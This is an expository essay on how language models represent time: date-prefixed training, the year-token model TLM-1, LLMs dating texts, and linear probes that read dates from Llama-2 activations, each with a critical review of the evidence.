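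A version of T5 without the news training had low entropy throughout, even though it was often wrong. The dated and undated models were both most uncertain about the facts that change most often, and became more uncertain in later years. In the dated model, entropy for the two more stable groups of facts stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then began to rise. Growing uncertainty makes sense for a city's coach or team, but not for the location of the Space Needle, which is as predictable for 2025 as for 2022. The model may have been uncertain because the prefix for a distant year was too unfamiliar.

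This is encouraging but weak evidence of calibration, because the test used only 86 sentences and entropy also depends on how many plausible answers a question has. More importantly, the researchers compared the models with common sense, because nobody knew the outcomes in 2021. Several of those years have now passed, so anyone with the models could check the probabilities against what happened.

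### Asking for text dated 2040

If a model learns what a year prefix means, a user could give it a future year. A participant in *GPT learning from smarter texts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposed tagging all training text with its source and date of publication. A story written in 1985 and set in 2034 would carry the tag 1985, so the model could learn to distinguish fiction about the future from text written in the future. A user could then request a textbook on fusion plant design with the tag 2040. The commenter thought that without tags, a model would probably treat such a title as something from a forum comment and produce rubbish.

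Some evidence suggests that a date in the prompt alone is not enough. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes informal tests in which a GPT-3.5 model judged whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, but its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted reports of midterm elections in years that had none. The paper tentatively concludes that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and suggests date tags in training as one remedy. But a tag for a future year such as 2040 would never have appeared in training. The model that Dhingra and colleagues trained with dates could not predict changes even one or two years ahead, though a much larger model might do better.

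The commenter also suggested a way to get forecasts without generating any text. Suppose we want to know whether France will be at war in 2040. We give the model a tag for the New York Times and that year, and read off the probability of a headline announcing the war. Calling the headline h, that probability is

P(h) = P(h | war) P(war) + P(h | no war) P(no war).

We want P(war), the probability of war, but the model gives us P(h), the probability of the headline. As an invented example, suppose the newspaper would use this exact headline for one in 1,000 of its articles if there were a war, and for one in a million if there were not. If the model gives the headline a probability of one in 10,000, the implied chance of war is about 10%. If editors would use this wording only half as often, the same output would imply about 20%. Comparing the headline's probability across several years removes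 some of this problem if the newspaper's habits stay the same.

The method also assumes that the newspaper reports accurately. That is usually a safe assumption for the outbreak of a war between major countries, but not for everything. In November 1948 the Chicago Daily Tribune announced that Dewey had defeated Truman, and a perfect predictor of the Tribune would have given that headline a high probability. As with the 48 chromosomes and the Enigma secret, the model would have forecast well what people would print, but a reader who took this as a forecast of the facts would have been misled.

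One could instead ask for a history book dated 2090 that describes 2040. Later authors correct many errors and learn many secrets, so the book's account should be closer to the truth. It would still be a forecast of what historians will believe, and it would depend on how well the model can predict fifty more years of research. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also notes that any tag is only something the model observes, and the model may assign some probability to the text being mislabelled.

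### Dates on web text

News articles usually carry a date, but most web pages have no reliable one. Developers generally know only when a crawler collected a page. *DatedGPT* (2026), which describes models with successive training cutoffs, notes that a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. The crawl date is enough to keep later text out of the training data. *TiMoE* (2025), a later project similar to the nine yearly models, uses it this way to train six models on successive two-year slices of the web. But a prefix made from the crawl date would give the model only the latest date the text could have been written.

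Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, avoided the problem by generating biographies of 25,000 invented people. Each person had 1,000 short records between 2000 and 2024 and typically changed employer ten times in that period. Zhao and Zhu put the year in front of all, half or none of the records. When they shuffled the records, including the year saved 0.69 bits per record. When each person's records came in chronological order, it saved at most 0.01 bits per record within a stretch of training, because a person's next record almost always repeated their previous one.

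The model trained on shuffled, dated records could answer questions about any of the years tested, while the one trained on ordered records did well only on the period it had just seen. In a causal intervention, Zhao and Zhu asked about an earlier year, replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from the same question about 2024, and measured how far the answer moved towards the one for 2024. The year had a strong effect from the first layer in the model trained on shuffled records. In the model trained on ordered records, the effect built up slowly and was weaker. Training therefore taught the models to rely on the year much more when it helped them predict the text.

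Dates also made the shuffled models easier to correct. Overwriting one fact took a median of 73 steps instead of 88 in the smallest model, and 87.5 instead of 118 in the largest, although the corrections for the models trained with dates also included a year. The benefit would probably be smaller on web pages, because real text contains clues from which a model could infer its date, and the biographies have none.

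Fabre and colleagues trained a model on web text in chronological order instead of adding dates. On four-option questions about 2024, it chose the right answer 38.6% of the time, while a model trained on shuffled text scored close to chance. On questions about 2020, the ordered model was right only 32.4% of the time. Mixing some 2020 text back in at the end of training slightly improved its answers about older facts but worsened those about newer ones. They conclude that models need a way to represent when each text originated.

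Tags could make a model work less well for users who don't supply them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with and without a label for the grammar behind each text. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the grammar from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was long. A model that always received the year in training might be bad at inferring it from a one-line question. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers a possible fix, which is to put web addresses in front of documents for the first 90% of training and leave them out for the rest, so that the model also learns to work without them. Training with dates could follow the same schedule.

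### Which of the four tests this bears on

Dhingra and colleagues' experiment bears most directly on the test of events after the cutoff. The dated model repeated the last answer it had learned and became less sure of it, as expected of a dated-belief model that has learned how often writers replace one name with another. A time-indexed world model with little ability to forecast would do the same. The experiment cannot distinguish the two models using errors corrected later or events that were secret at the time, because TempLAMA consists of facts such as team membership and public office, which reporters mostly got right immediately.

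It also partly covers the test in which a researcher changes the date and checks whether connected facts change together. Changing the prefix changed the answer, but Dhingra and colleagues scored each sentence separately. TempLAMA could support the fuller test, since it has sentences about both who heads a government and what position a given politician holds. If the prefix changes from 2014 to 2017, the model's answer for Theresa May's position should change to prime minister, and its answer for the head of the UK government should change from David Cameron to Theresa May.

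## A model trained to guess the year a text was written

Dhingra and colleagues gave their model the year of each article, whereas TLM-1 usually has to guess it. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, trained TLM-1 on American English from 1990 to 2019 to fill in both missing words and missing years. One can therefore ask it who was president in 1995 either by supplying the year and hiding the name or by supplying the name and hiding the year, but the answers are inconsistent.

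### How TLM-1 learns to date a text

TLM-1 is an encoder, a network that reads a whole passage at once and can use the words on both sides of a gap. Duderstadt and Helm put one of 30 special tokens, one for each year, at the start of every passage. During training they hid this token 90% of the time, and also hid short runs of up to four tokens in the passage itself. Training lowered the sum

L = 0.5 × L(year) + L(words),

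where the first term measures how badly the model guessed hidden years and the second how badly it guessed hidden words.

An earlier model of the same design, TempoBERT, gave the year no more weight than any other token in the passage. Wang, Jatowt and colleagues (2023) report in *BiTimeBERT* that TempoBERT dated sentences slightly worse than an ordinary BERT model trained on the task. Duderstadt and Helm had to raise the year's weight before TLM-1 dated texts well enough.

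The passages come from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of speech transcripts, fiction, magazines, newspapers, academic writing and subtitles. It also contains blogs and other web pages, but these all date from 2012, so Duderstadt and Helm left them out. The remaining 750 million words were too few to train a model from random weights, so the researchers started from Ettin, an encoder with 400 million weights already trained on undated text.

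TLM-1 identifies the exact year 70% of the time, compared with about 3% for blind guessing, and correctly predicts 54% of hidden words. Duderstadt and Helm report these figures with their training curves and don't mention setting aside any texts for testing. The model was trained on the whole collection twice, so it may have memorized some passages.

Identifying one year out of 30 takes log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits. If the 70% accuracy is taken at face value and all years are equally common, the model must have extracted at least 2.6 of those bits from the text. A text provides exactly as many bits about its year as the year would save in predicting the text. For an ideal predictor, knowing the year can therefore never save more than 4.9 bits over a whole passage, or about 0.01 bits per token for a 500-token passage. This helps explain why the year prefix in the previous section saved so little. Without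 the prefix, a good model loses a few bits on the first words that indicate the year and very little after that.

### Asking about the president in both directions

Duderstadt and Helm's main example is the sentence "President ___ made a speech today". The direct way to query TLM-1 is to supply the year and compare the probabilities of different names. The model then gives Obama the highest probability for every year, including 1990, when he was at law school.

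Bayes' rule gives another route to the same probability:

P(name | sentence, year) = P(name | sentence) × P(year | name, sentence) / P(year | sentence).

The first factor on the right is the probability of the name when the year is unknown. Duderstadt and Helm suspect that this factor causes the problem, because Ettin's undated training text or an imbalance in their own collection favours Obama. They get P(year | name, sentence) by writing a name into the gap, hiding the year and reading off the model's probabilities for the 30 years. They get P(year | sentence) by hiding both the name and the year. This probability is the same for every name, so it doesn't affect which name is most probable.

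They then replace the model's value for the first factor with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four most likely names. (Five presidents served in those years, but two had the surname Bush.) With this change, the model recovers each president's term.

The change can reverse an answer, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that without a year, the model gives Obama a probability of 90% and Clinton 3%. Suppose also that it gives the Clinton sentence a 10% chance of dating from 1995 and the Obama sentence 0.5%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each name gives 0.0045 for Obama and 0.003 for Clinton, so the answer is Obama. If both names start out equally probable, the answer is Clinton, who is then twenty times as probable as Obama.

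This explanation seems incomplete to me. It works here only because the invented model gives the Obama sentence a 0.5% chance of dating from 1995. A model with accurate and mutually consistent probabilities would put that chance very near zero, too low for any general preference for Obama to make up for. But TLM-1's probabilities need not be consistent. The year was visible in only a tenth of its training passages, so it was trained far more on predicting the year from words than on predicting words from the year. Duderstadt and Helm suspect that hiding the year less often would improve the direct answers and make the dating worse.

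Someone who had tried only the direct query would have wrongly concluded that TLM-1 had learned nothing about when each president served.

### The curve formed by the year tokens

In TLM-1, each year token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts. Duderstadt and Helm gave all 30 embeddings the same starting values, so no two years began closer together than any others. The training objective also treats the years as unrelated categories. If a passage dates from 1995, a guess of 1996 is penalized as much as an equally confident guess of 2015.

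After training, the embeddings lay along a curve in nearly perfect chronological order. Duderstadt and Helm reduced the curve to a single dimension and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of years is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Tau was 0.98, which means only four or five of the 435 pairs were in the wrong order. The researchers take this as evidence that the model is learning to reconstruct how language changes over time.

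The order shows that TLM-1 picked up the similarity between texts from neighbouring years. It is much weaker evidence that the model learned anything like a history of the period, because far simpler methods produce the same shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines word embeddings that record only which words tend to occur near each other in Wikipedia. The years 1910 and 1915 occur together more often than 1910 and 1980, and the excess falls off roughly as exp(−d/σ), where d is the gap between two years and σ is a constant. Karkada and colleagues derived an ordered curve for the years from this pattern alone, and showed that a linear probe can recover the year from such embeddings.

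TLM-1 differs in that its year tokens never occur together, since each passage has exactly one. But Karkada and colleagues tested a similar case with the months, which form a circle. When they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" occur more in some seasons than others, and this was enough to order the months. Gradual changes in vocabulary could order TLM-1's years in the same way.

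*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of regularity and derives the circle of fifths from the statistics of musical chords. Chords are neither true nor false, so this sort of geometry can't be a sign that a model represents facts. If every newspaper from 1990 to 2019 had printed only falsehoods that changed gradually, the year tokens would probably have formed much the same curve.

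### What gives a text's date away

Spelling can help date a text. "To-day" and "to-morrow" with hyphens suggest the nineteenth or early twentieth century, and Portuguese texts from before the spelling reforms have "annos" for "anos". Other clues include prices, such as red blankets advertised at $1.98 a pair, and new words, such as "selfies". These examples come from the test material in *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Raihan and Zampieri, 2026).

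People's names are probably the most useful clue to when a modern news article was written. For example, Wang, Jatowt and Cai (2024) note that Sam Altman's name suggests a text from about 2022 or later. They ran a name-recognition program on 50,000 New York Times articles and found nearly five people's names per article, but only one named product per ten articles and one named event per thirteen. The true gap is likely smaller, because the program is much worse at recognizing products and events. Place names are common but are weak clues, because places such as Paris appear in newspapers from both 1889 and today.

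Most of these clues set only an earliest date. A text that mentions selfies can't be from 1950, but one that mentions the Great Depression may have been written decades after it. To rule out a later date, a model needs signs that the author did not yet know some later word or piece of news, and missing knowledge is harder to detect than a name. Raihan and Zampieri's material includes a sentence predicting that by 1971 about a third of an electricity company's output would be nuclear. The sentence describes 1971, and only its future tense shows that it was written earlier.

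A text still contains clues to its date after the names are removed. In finance, researchers worry that a model will recognize the company and the period in an old document and use what it has learned about later events. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes how some researchers try to prevent this by replacing company names with placeholders, while others paraphrase the whole text because the context can also identify the company.

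### How well ordinary models date text

Ordinary language models aren't trained specifically to name the year a text was written, but Raihan and Zampieri tested how well seven of them could date texts. Three were large commercial models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and four were small open models with 4 to 9 billion weights. Each model had to assign extracts of 10, 50 or 100 tokens to a period. The extracts came from Portuguese texts spanning five centuries, British books from three seventy-year periods between 1710 and 1920, and English news from 1700 to 2010.

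For comparison, they trained a much simpler program on the same task. It gives each word a weight for each period and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. The scores below are again F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the periods. The F1 score for a period combines the share of its texts that the model found with the share of the model's guesses for that period that were right.

| | Word counts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, five examples | Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) |
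|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, 10 tokens | 51 | 50 | 61 | 18 |
| Portuguese, 100 tokens | 69 | 71 | 96 | 36 |
| British books, 10 tokens | 70 | 52 | 48 | 17 |
| British books, 100 tokens | 78 | 78 | 87 | 34 |
| English news, 10 tokens | 71 | 46 | 52 | 16 |
| English news, 100 tokens | 72 | 80 | 91 | 31 |

On 10-token extracts, the word counter beat all seven language models when the models were given no examples. On 100-token extracts with five examples, GPT-4o scored well above the word counter. The news scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes about four periods for that set, while its published prompt lists sixteen.

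Memorization may account for part of GPT-4o's success, and Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models may have seen the test texts in training. One of their sample prompts contains the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that recognizes the novel can answer with its publication date, 1813, without knowing how people wrote at the time.

When prompted, Gemma 2 scored 34 on the British books, about what random guessing among three periods would give. After training on dated examples, it scored 75 on those books, 73 on the Portuguese texts and 78 on the news. The low scores from prompting therefore don't show that the small models lacked information about dates. As with TLM-1 and the presidents, a model may use such information for one kind of prediction but fail to produce it when asked another way. The extra training could also have taught Gemma 2 the clues from scratch, though,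 and it ended up only slightly better than the word counter overall.

### Whether dating a text takes a picture of the world

The word counter is a list of weights with no representation of any event, person or place, yet it does well at dating texts to periods of seventy or a hundred years. Coarse dating therefore doesn't require a representation of the world.

Another of Raihan and Zampieri's experiments supports the same conclusion. They had the three commercial models write new passages in the vocabulary, syntax and conventions of each period, then had the small models date them. The small models that had trained on real dated texts dated these imitations about as well as authentic texts. Of twelve scores, six were higher for the imitations and six were lower, none by more than 12 points. Every imitation was written in the 2020s, yet these models largely assigned them to the periods they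 imitated.

A text can therefore have the style of one period and the knowledge of another. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) test how well models write as if from the past, and score style and knowledge separately. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that periods of English and Chinese also form curves inside ordinary models. They tried to subtract the style from a period's representation to see whether any limit on knowledge remains.

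Guessing the exact year within three decades is harder, and TLM-1 must rely on finer clues than spelling. But these clues can still be facts about writing. In the notation of the first section, B(t, p) is the share of writers at time t who would assert p. If each year contributes the same number of texts, the probability that a text asserting p dates from year t is

P(t | p) = B(t, p) / Σₛ B(s, p),

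where the sum runs over all the years s. The truth of p does not appear in the formula. A false claim can even be the better clue. The figure of 48 chromosomes places a textbook within a few decades, while textbooks have given the correct number ever since 1956.

Dating some texts takes more than a table of who wrote what when. Suppose a mother writes that her son, born on the day of the first moon landing, started school this morning. The words "moon landing" point to 1969, but the letter must be from the mid-1970s, and to work that out a model needs to know roughly how old children are when they start school. This example doesn't distinguish a time-indexed world model from a dated-belief model, because everyone involved has true beliefs about moon landings and schools. An undated diary that described a solar eclipse would be a better test, since astronomers can calculate when one was visible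 from a given town, whatever people wrote about it. Duderstadt and Helm don't report which passages TLM-1 dated correctly or which words it relied on, so there is no way to tell whether it does this kind of reasoning.

### Word meanings and the national mood

Duderstadt and Helm built TLM-1 to study how language changes, and a model of what people wrote suits that purpose. They hid a given word in sentences that contained it and recorded which other words the model would put in its place in each period. In the early 1990s, the substitutes for "cell" came from biology ("tissue", "bone") or confinement ("cage", "wall"). Later substitutes included "flip", "camera" and "smart", because people had begun to write about cell phones.

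To test this more widely, they measured how sharply the substitutes divided into groups by period, on a scale where 0 means no division. The median was around 0.2 for 50 words that had gained a new meaning, such as "tweet" and "cloud", and around 0.02 for the number words from "one" to "twenty". Number words are an easy comparison, though, because the natural substitute for a number is another number in any year. Ordinary nouns with stable meanings would have made a stricter test.

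The results on national mood are harder to accept. For the sentence "I am generally ___ about the future", the probabilities of "happy", "good" and "comfortable" fell between 1990 and 2019, while those of "concerned" and "cautious" rose. Duderstadt and Helm conclude that sentiment about the future in the United States became more negative. But their method starts by giving 25 candidate words equal probability, so common and rare answers count alike, and the result depends on how strongly each word is associated with each year. If writers had come to use "concerned" more often on every subject, its probability could rise without any change in how people felt about the future.

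Duderstadt and Helm also interpret changes in how TLM-1 fills the blank in "The United States is a ___ country". The word "young" became less likely, which they connect with an ageing population. People who call the United States a young country usually mean that its history is short, though Americans did get older on average. They link a rise in "federal" to the growth of federal power, and speculate that a shift from "rich" to "powerful" might be related to the national debt. In each case they infer how the country was from what people wrote, and TLM-1 offers no support for that inference. They caution at the outset that the model reflects its training texts and may not generalize to people whose language is missing from them.

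### Where TLM-1 stands on the four tests

TLM-1 would treat errors corrected between 1990 and 2019 much as it treats presidents. In the 1990s, biologists commonly estimated that humans have about 100,000 genes, and the estimate is now closer to 20,000. The reversed query would presumably favour the high number for the 1990s and lower numbers for later years. As with the chromosomes, both kinds of model would give these answers. Secrets revealed late pose the same problem, because TLM-1's output reflects what appeared in print.

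TLM-1 is most relevant to the test in which a researcher changes the date and checks whether connected facts change together. When asked directly, it fails this test because changing the year doesn't even change which president it names. The reversed query does give a different president for each period, but it scores each name separately. Running it on vice-presidents and first ladies would probably recover their terms too. That would show only that TLM-1 associates each name with the right years, which it could have learned one name at a time.

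For events after the cutoff, Duderstadt and Helm suggest an experiment they have not run. The year tokens lie on a smooth curve, so one could extend it beyond 2019 to create a token for 2025 and see which words the model predicts. The predictions could be checked against texts written since 2019. Extending the curve might well capture trends already under way, such as the spread of a new word, but it seems unlikely to produce the name of a virus unknown in 2019.

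## Reading dates from the internal activity of Llama-2

Unlike TLM-1, most language models don't have a token for every year, so any representation of dates must be in their activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for one in Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Given the activations for a name such as "Cleopatra", a linear probe could predict roughly when the person had died.

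### Three lists of dated names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists. The first has 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with up to 350 of the most famous from each decade. The second has 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, each with its creator, as in "Stephen King's It". The third has 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. To get headlines about events that happened at a definite time, they kept only articles from the first ten pages and from desks that cover current events, and dropped headlines with a question mark.

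They ran each name or headline through the model and recorded the activations of its last token at every layer. In the largest model, that gives 8,192 numbers per name at each layer. The activations for all the names form a matrix A, with one row per name, and the dates form a column Y. A ridge regression picks the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

which has the solution W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. The first term is the squared error of the predicted dates. The second penalizes large weights, because a regression with thousands of weights can otherwise fit accidental patterns in the names it has seen. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on names they had not used to fit it, and kept all the works of any one creator on the same side of the split.

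The main measure is R², the share of the variation in dates that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average date. For the 70-billion-weight model, R² was 0.835 for death years, 0.885 for release dates and 0.746 for headlines. If the headlines are spread evenly over the eleven years, an R² of 0.746 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 years, compared with 3.2 years for always guessing the middle of the period. The smallest model did worse, especially on headlines (0.564).

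The fit improved over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely changed it, so a linear function can probably extract most of the information about dates that the activations contain. Asking for the release date before giving the title also made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before a name made the fit worse. Reading the activations at a full stop added after a headline made it noticeably better, perhaps because the model summarises the sentence there.

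Most of the names don't contain dates, so the model had to supply the dates from what it had learned in training. Some names do hint at a period. For example, someone who had never heard of Blanche of Castile would probably not place her in the twentieth century.

### Whether the timeline is in the model or in the probe

A model could represent decades as separate labels, with unrelated directions in its activations for "the 1960s" and "the 1970s". A regression could then multiply each label by the right year and add up the results. Its predictions would look like a timeline even though the model's labels had no order.

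To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted new probes without any names from one century (for the figures), one decade (for the works) or one year (for the headlines), then used each probe to date the missing names. If the model had only labels, the probe would have learned no value for the missing label. In a separate test, they left out a whole type of entry, such as books, and used a probe fitted mostly on songs to date them.

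They scored these tests by what they call proximity error. For each name, this is the share of names whose predicted dates fall closer to its true date than its own predicted date does. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. The results for the largest model were:

| | Historical figures | Works | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period included | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| Period left out | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.200 |
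| Type included | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.144 |
| Type left out | 0.149 | 0.271 | 0.219 |

Leaving out a period hardly changed the error for dates in it. When they ran the same test on a world map and left out a country, the error for places in it more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164. They still call the evidence weak, because the labels might not follow the boundaries of decades. A label such as "the postwar years" would cover parts of several. The test is also fairly easy for dates. A missing decade usually lies between two that the probe was trained on, so the probe will place it about right if the model represents neighbouring decades similarly.

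The results for types were more mixed. For works, the error rose substantially, but the probe still put them in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the predictions were shifted as a group because songs, films and books are spread differently over the years.

### Neurons that respond to dates

None of this shows that Llama-2 uses the dates, so Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds something back to them. Some of these neurons predicted dates fairly well by themselves, including one in the smallest model that had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works.

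They held that neuron at a series of fixed values while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for a famous song, a film and a book. They repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. The experiment is a causal intervention, but it covers only three works and tests the neuron, not the direction that the probe had found.

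In a second intervention, they set a neuron to zero and looked for the places in Wikipedia where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, nearly all of the ten worst cases were song and album titles, mostly from the early 1990s. One example came from a sentence about a fourth single released in June 1993. That makes sense if the neuron helps to narrow down which album an artist had out at the time. For the neuron with the 0.77 correlation, two of the ten were digits in a year and most of the rest were again names or titles. The lists contain only the worst cases, so they don't show how much the neurons matter in general.

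Gurnee and Tegmark consider the neurons very strong evidence that the model uses its representations of time. The interventions show that at least one neuron correlated with dates can affect the decade the model predicts. But showing that the model relies on the timeline the probe found would require testing many more works and intervening on the probe's own direction.

### Which date the probe found

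For the figures and the works, the probe predicts the time described, not when the text was written. Cleopatra died in 30 BC, but almost all of Llama-2's training text about her was written many centuries later. A model could encode when thousands of people died and still be unable to distinguish a text written in 1950 from one written in 2020.

The headlines come closer, since the two dates nearly coincide in news. But the probe may date a headline from the event it reports. One headline reports that fewer pilgrims than usual had arrived in Mecca for the hajj and that they were keeping their distance from each other. Anyone who knows about the pandemic can place that event in 2020 without knowing how newspapers were written that year. Gurnee and Tegmark made this explanation more likely by filtering out headlines without a definite event.

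The list does include one kind of article, the obituary, that can be published long after the time it describes. An obituary printed in 2015 may be mostly about things the person did in the 1960s. If the probe dated obituaries too early, it would be at least partly predicting the time described. A larger version of this test would use history books, or newspaper articles marking the anniversary of a battle.

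### "Basic ingredients of a world model"

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that modern language models have rich representations of space and time in the real world, and with them the basic ingredients of a world model. They contrast this with the view that the models learn only an enormous collection of superficial statistics. They write "ingredients" because they conjecture, but have not shown, that a fuller causal model underlies the timelines.

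The main difficulty is that the dates in their lists are also the dates people believe. They took the death years from a database of notable people, which records what historians have concluded. In the notation of the first section, they fitted the probe to B(t, p), the beliefs of recent writers, but treated it as I(t, p), the facts. For Carl Sagan the two agree, but for the earliest figures the record may be legend. In Roman tradition, Romulus died in about 716 BC, but many historians doubt that he ever lived. A probe that placed his death in the eighth century BC would match the record even if the date came from a legend. Only dates that historians corrected after the training cutoff could separate the two kinds of model, and the list of 37,539 names probably contains very few of them.

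The shape of the timeline doesn't settle it either. Karkada and colleagues, whose derivation of ordered years from word counts was discussed with TLM-1, set out to explain this experiment. In their theory, each main component of the embeddings is a wave along the timeline. The slowest wave rises steadily from the first year to the last, so it alone can put the years in order. Faster waves add detail, and a linear probe can combine them to recover the exact year.

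This gives a different reading of another of Gurnee and Tegmark's results. When they restricted the probe to the few directions along which activations vary most, it got the order of the dates right long before it got the dates themselves right. They took the gap as further evidence that the model explicitly represents time, in its own coordinates, which the probe must convert to years. But simple word embeddings should behave in much the same way. (The match is not exact, because Karkada and colleagues worked with the years themselves, written as numbers, and not with names like Cleopatra.)

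Defenders of the world model can reply that words from one period occur together because the things they describe existed together, but a period's false beliefs also make words occur together. For example, "aether" and "Lorentz" occur together although there is no aether.

### A readable date that the model did not need

The other objection is that a probe may find information the model doesn't use. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked models how many days lie between two dates, such as March 15th and June 22nd. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, answered 42% correctly. A probe could recover the day of the year from the model's activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.981 at the layer they studied. When they removed the directions the probe had used, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, no more than when they removed random directions.

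At the same layer, they used distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find the directions that the answers depend on. Removing four of these directions reduced accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing four random directions had almost no effect.

The two sets of directions were 88° apart on average, about what we would expect if they were unrelated. In a space of d dimensions, the typical angle between two random subspaces of k dimensions is about arccos √(k/d), which is 88.3° for k = 2 and d = 2,304. Fadnavis and colleagues explain that the probe's direction depends on how the activations vary with the date, while the other direction depends on how the answer varies with the activations, and training doesn't force the two to align. They found the same pattern in four models with up to 9 billion weights, and also in simple addition.

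They also ran the probe on Pythia 1.4B before any training, and R² was already 0.956. The dates were in the prompt, and even random weights preserve enough of the difference between "March" and "June" for a regression to recover them. A high R² on dates stated in the prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything. (In *Time in the Residual Stream*, a 2026 paper on how models represent how far off an event is, probes for random directions and shuffled labels stayed at chance, but neither control replaces a test on an untrained model.) Gurnee and Tegmark's result is less open to this objection, because an untrained network contains no information about when Cleopatra died.

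It is unclear whether the objection carries over to Llama-2, because Fadnavis and colleagues probed for the day of the year in arithmetic problems about dates, not for the year of a person or a text. It is also unclear what the four crucial directions represent. The features closest to them at that layer respond to forms of the verb "to be", which appear in the questions. Removing the directions may have stopped the model from detecting that it had to calculate a duration, in which case the dates themselves could be represented elsewhere.

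A more general reason to be careful with the 0.6 points is that removing a probe's direction seldom removes the information, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a model writes the same quantity y into two places, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Deleting the first leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y just as well from the second. Jiang found this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Removing one direction often had no effect, but most models lost most of their accuracy when directions were removed one after another until new probes were close to guessing. This usually took dozens of directions. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried two more thorough methods of erasure, which had no effect either, but their comparison allowed each method to remove only four directions, so the information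 about dates may well have survived.

The experiment shows only that Gemma 2 didn't need the particular directions that the probe had found. The model probably still needed the date, since counting the days between two dates requires both dates.

Directions found by probes sometimes affect a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a direction found by a truth probe changed a model's behaviour on 18% of statements. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* used interventions to find a single direction through which a year in the prompt affects verb tense, and *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identifies two routes from a stated date to the model's answer. The last two papers study dates given by the user, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for the timeline in Llama-2.

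### Ordered years and better answers

If models calculate with an internal timeline, those with a more linear one should answer questions about time better. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 15,000 questions in five languages, covering date arithmetic, time zone conversion and the order of two events. For each model and language, they also fitted linear probes to dates from 1990 to 2024 and used R² to measure how well the dates lie along a line.

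In English and Chinese, models with more orderly dates tended to answer more accurately, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. The correlation was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and close to zero in Hausa (0.10). These figures combine days, months and years, and the year usually correlated most strongly with accuracy.

In Hausa, the trouble seems to start earlier, in the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. The tokenizer splits the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three meaningless pieces. Models whose tokenizers broke up Hausa dates more badly did worse at arithmetic with them (a correlation of −0.97). In a regression on 285,000 answers, how the tokenizer split the dates was also the better predictor of a correct answer in Hausa and Arabic, while the order of the dates was the better predictor in English, German and Chinese, which have plenty of training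 text.

Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, and that two languages are a small basis for generalizing about languages with less text. A model with better training could have both a neater line of years and better arithmetic without using the line to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2 appeared not to use its most readable dates, so this is a real possibility. The 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 got 19% of the English questions right and the 4-billion-weight version 55%, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how well a model copes with having to answer immediately. And since the years were again in the prompt, the result is evidence about calculating with dates, not about inferring when a text was written.

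### The order of training

A probe that seems to read dates could instead be reading the order in which the model received its training text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed in *Fresh in Memory* that a probe can read this order too. They took Llama-3.2-1B, a small later model from Meta, and trained it further in six stages, each on questions and answers about a different set of famous people. They replaced every name with an invented one that the model could not have seen before. The six sets were otherwise alike, so nothing in the text indicated the stage.

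When the researchers averaged the activations for the names from each stage, the six averages lay along a line in training order. A probe could tell names from the first stage from names from the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not been fitted on. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, particularly early ones. Accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, when they mixed all six sets together from the start of training.

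The direction seems to track how recently the model last trained on a name. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one of the earlier sets at the end, its average moved to the most recent position. But recency can't fully explain the result. After they trained the model for 30 more rounds on all six sets mixed together, every name was equally recent, yet the probe still correctly distinguished first-stage names from last-stage names 63% of the time. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence did not account for the effect.

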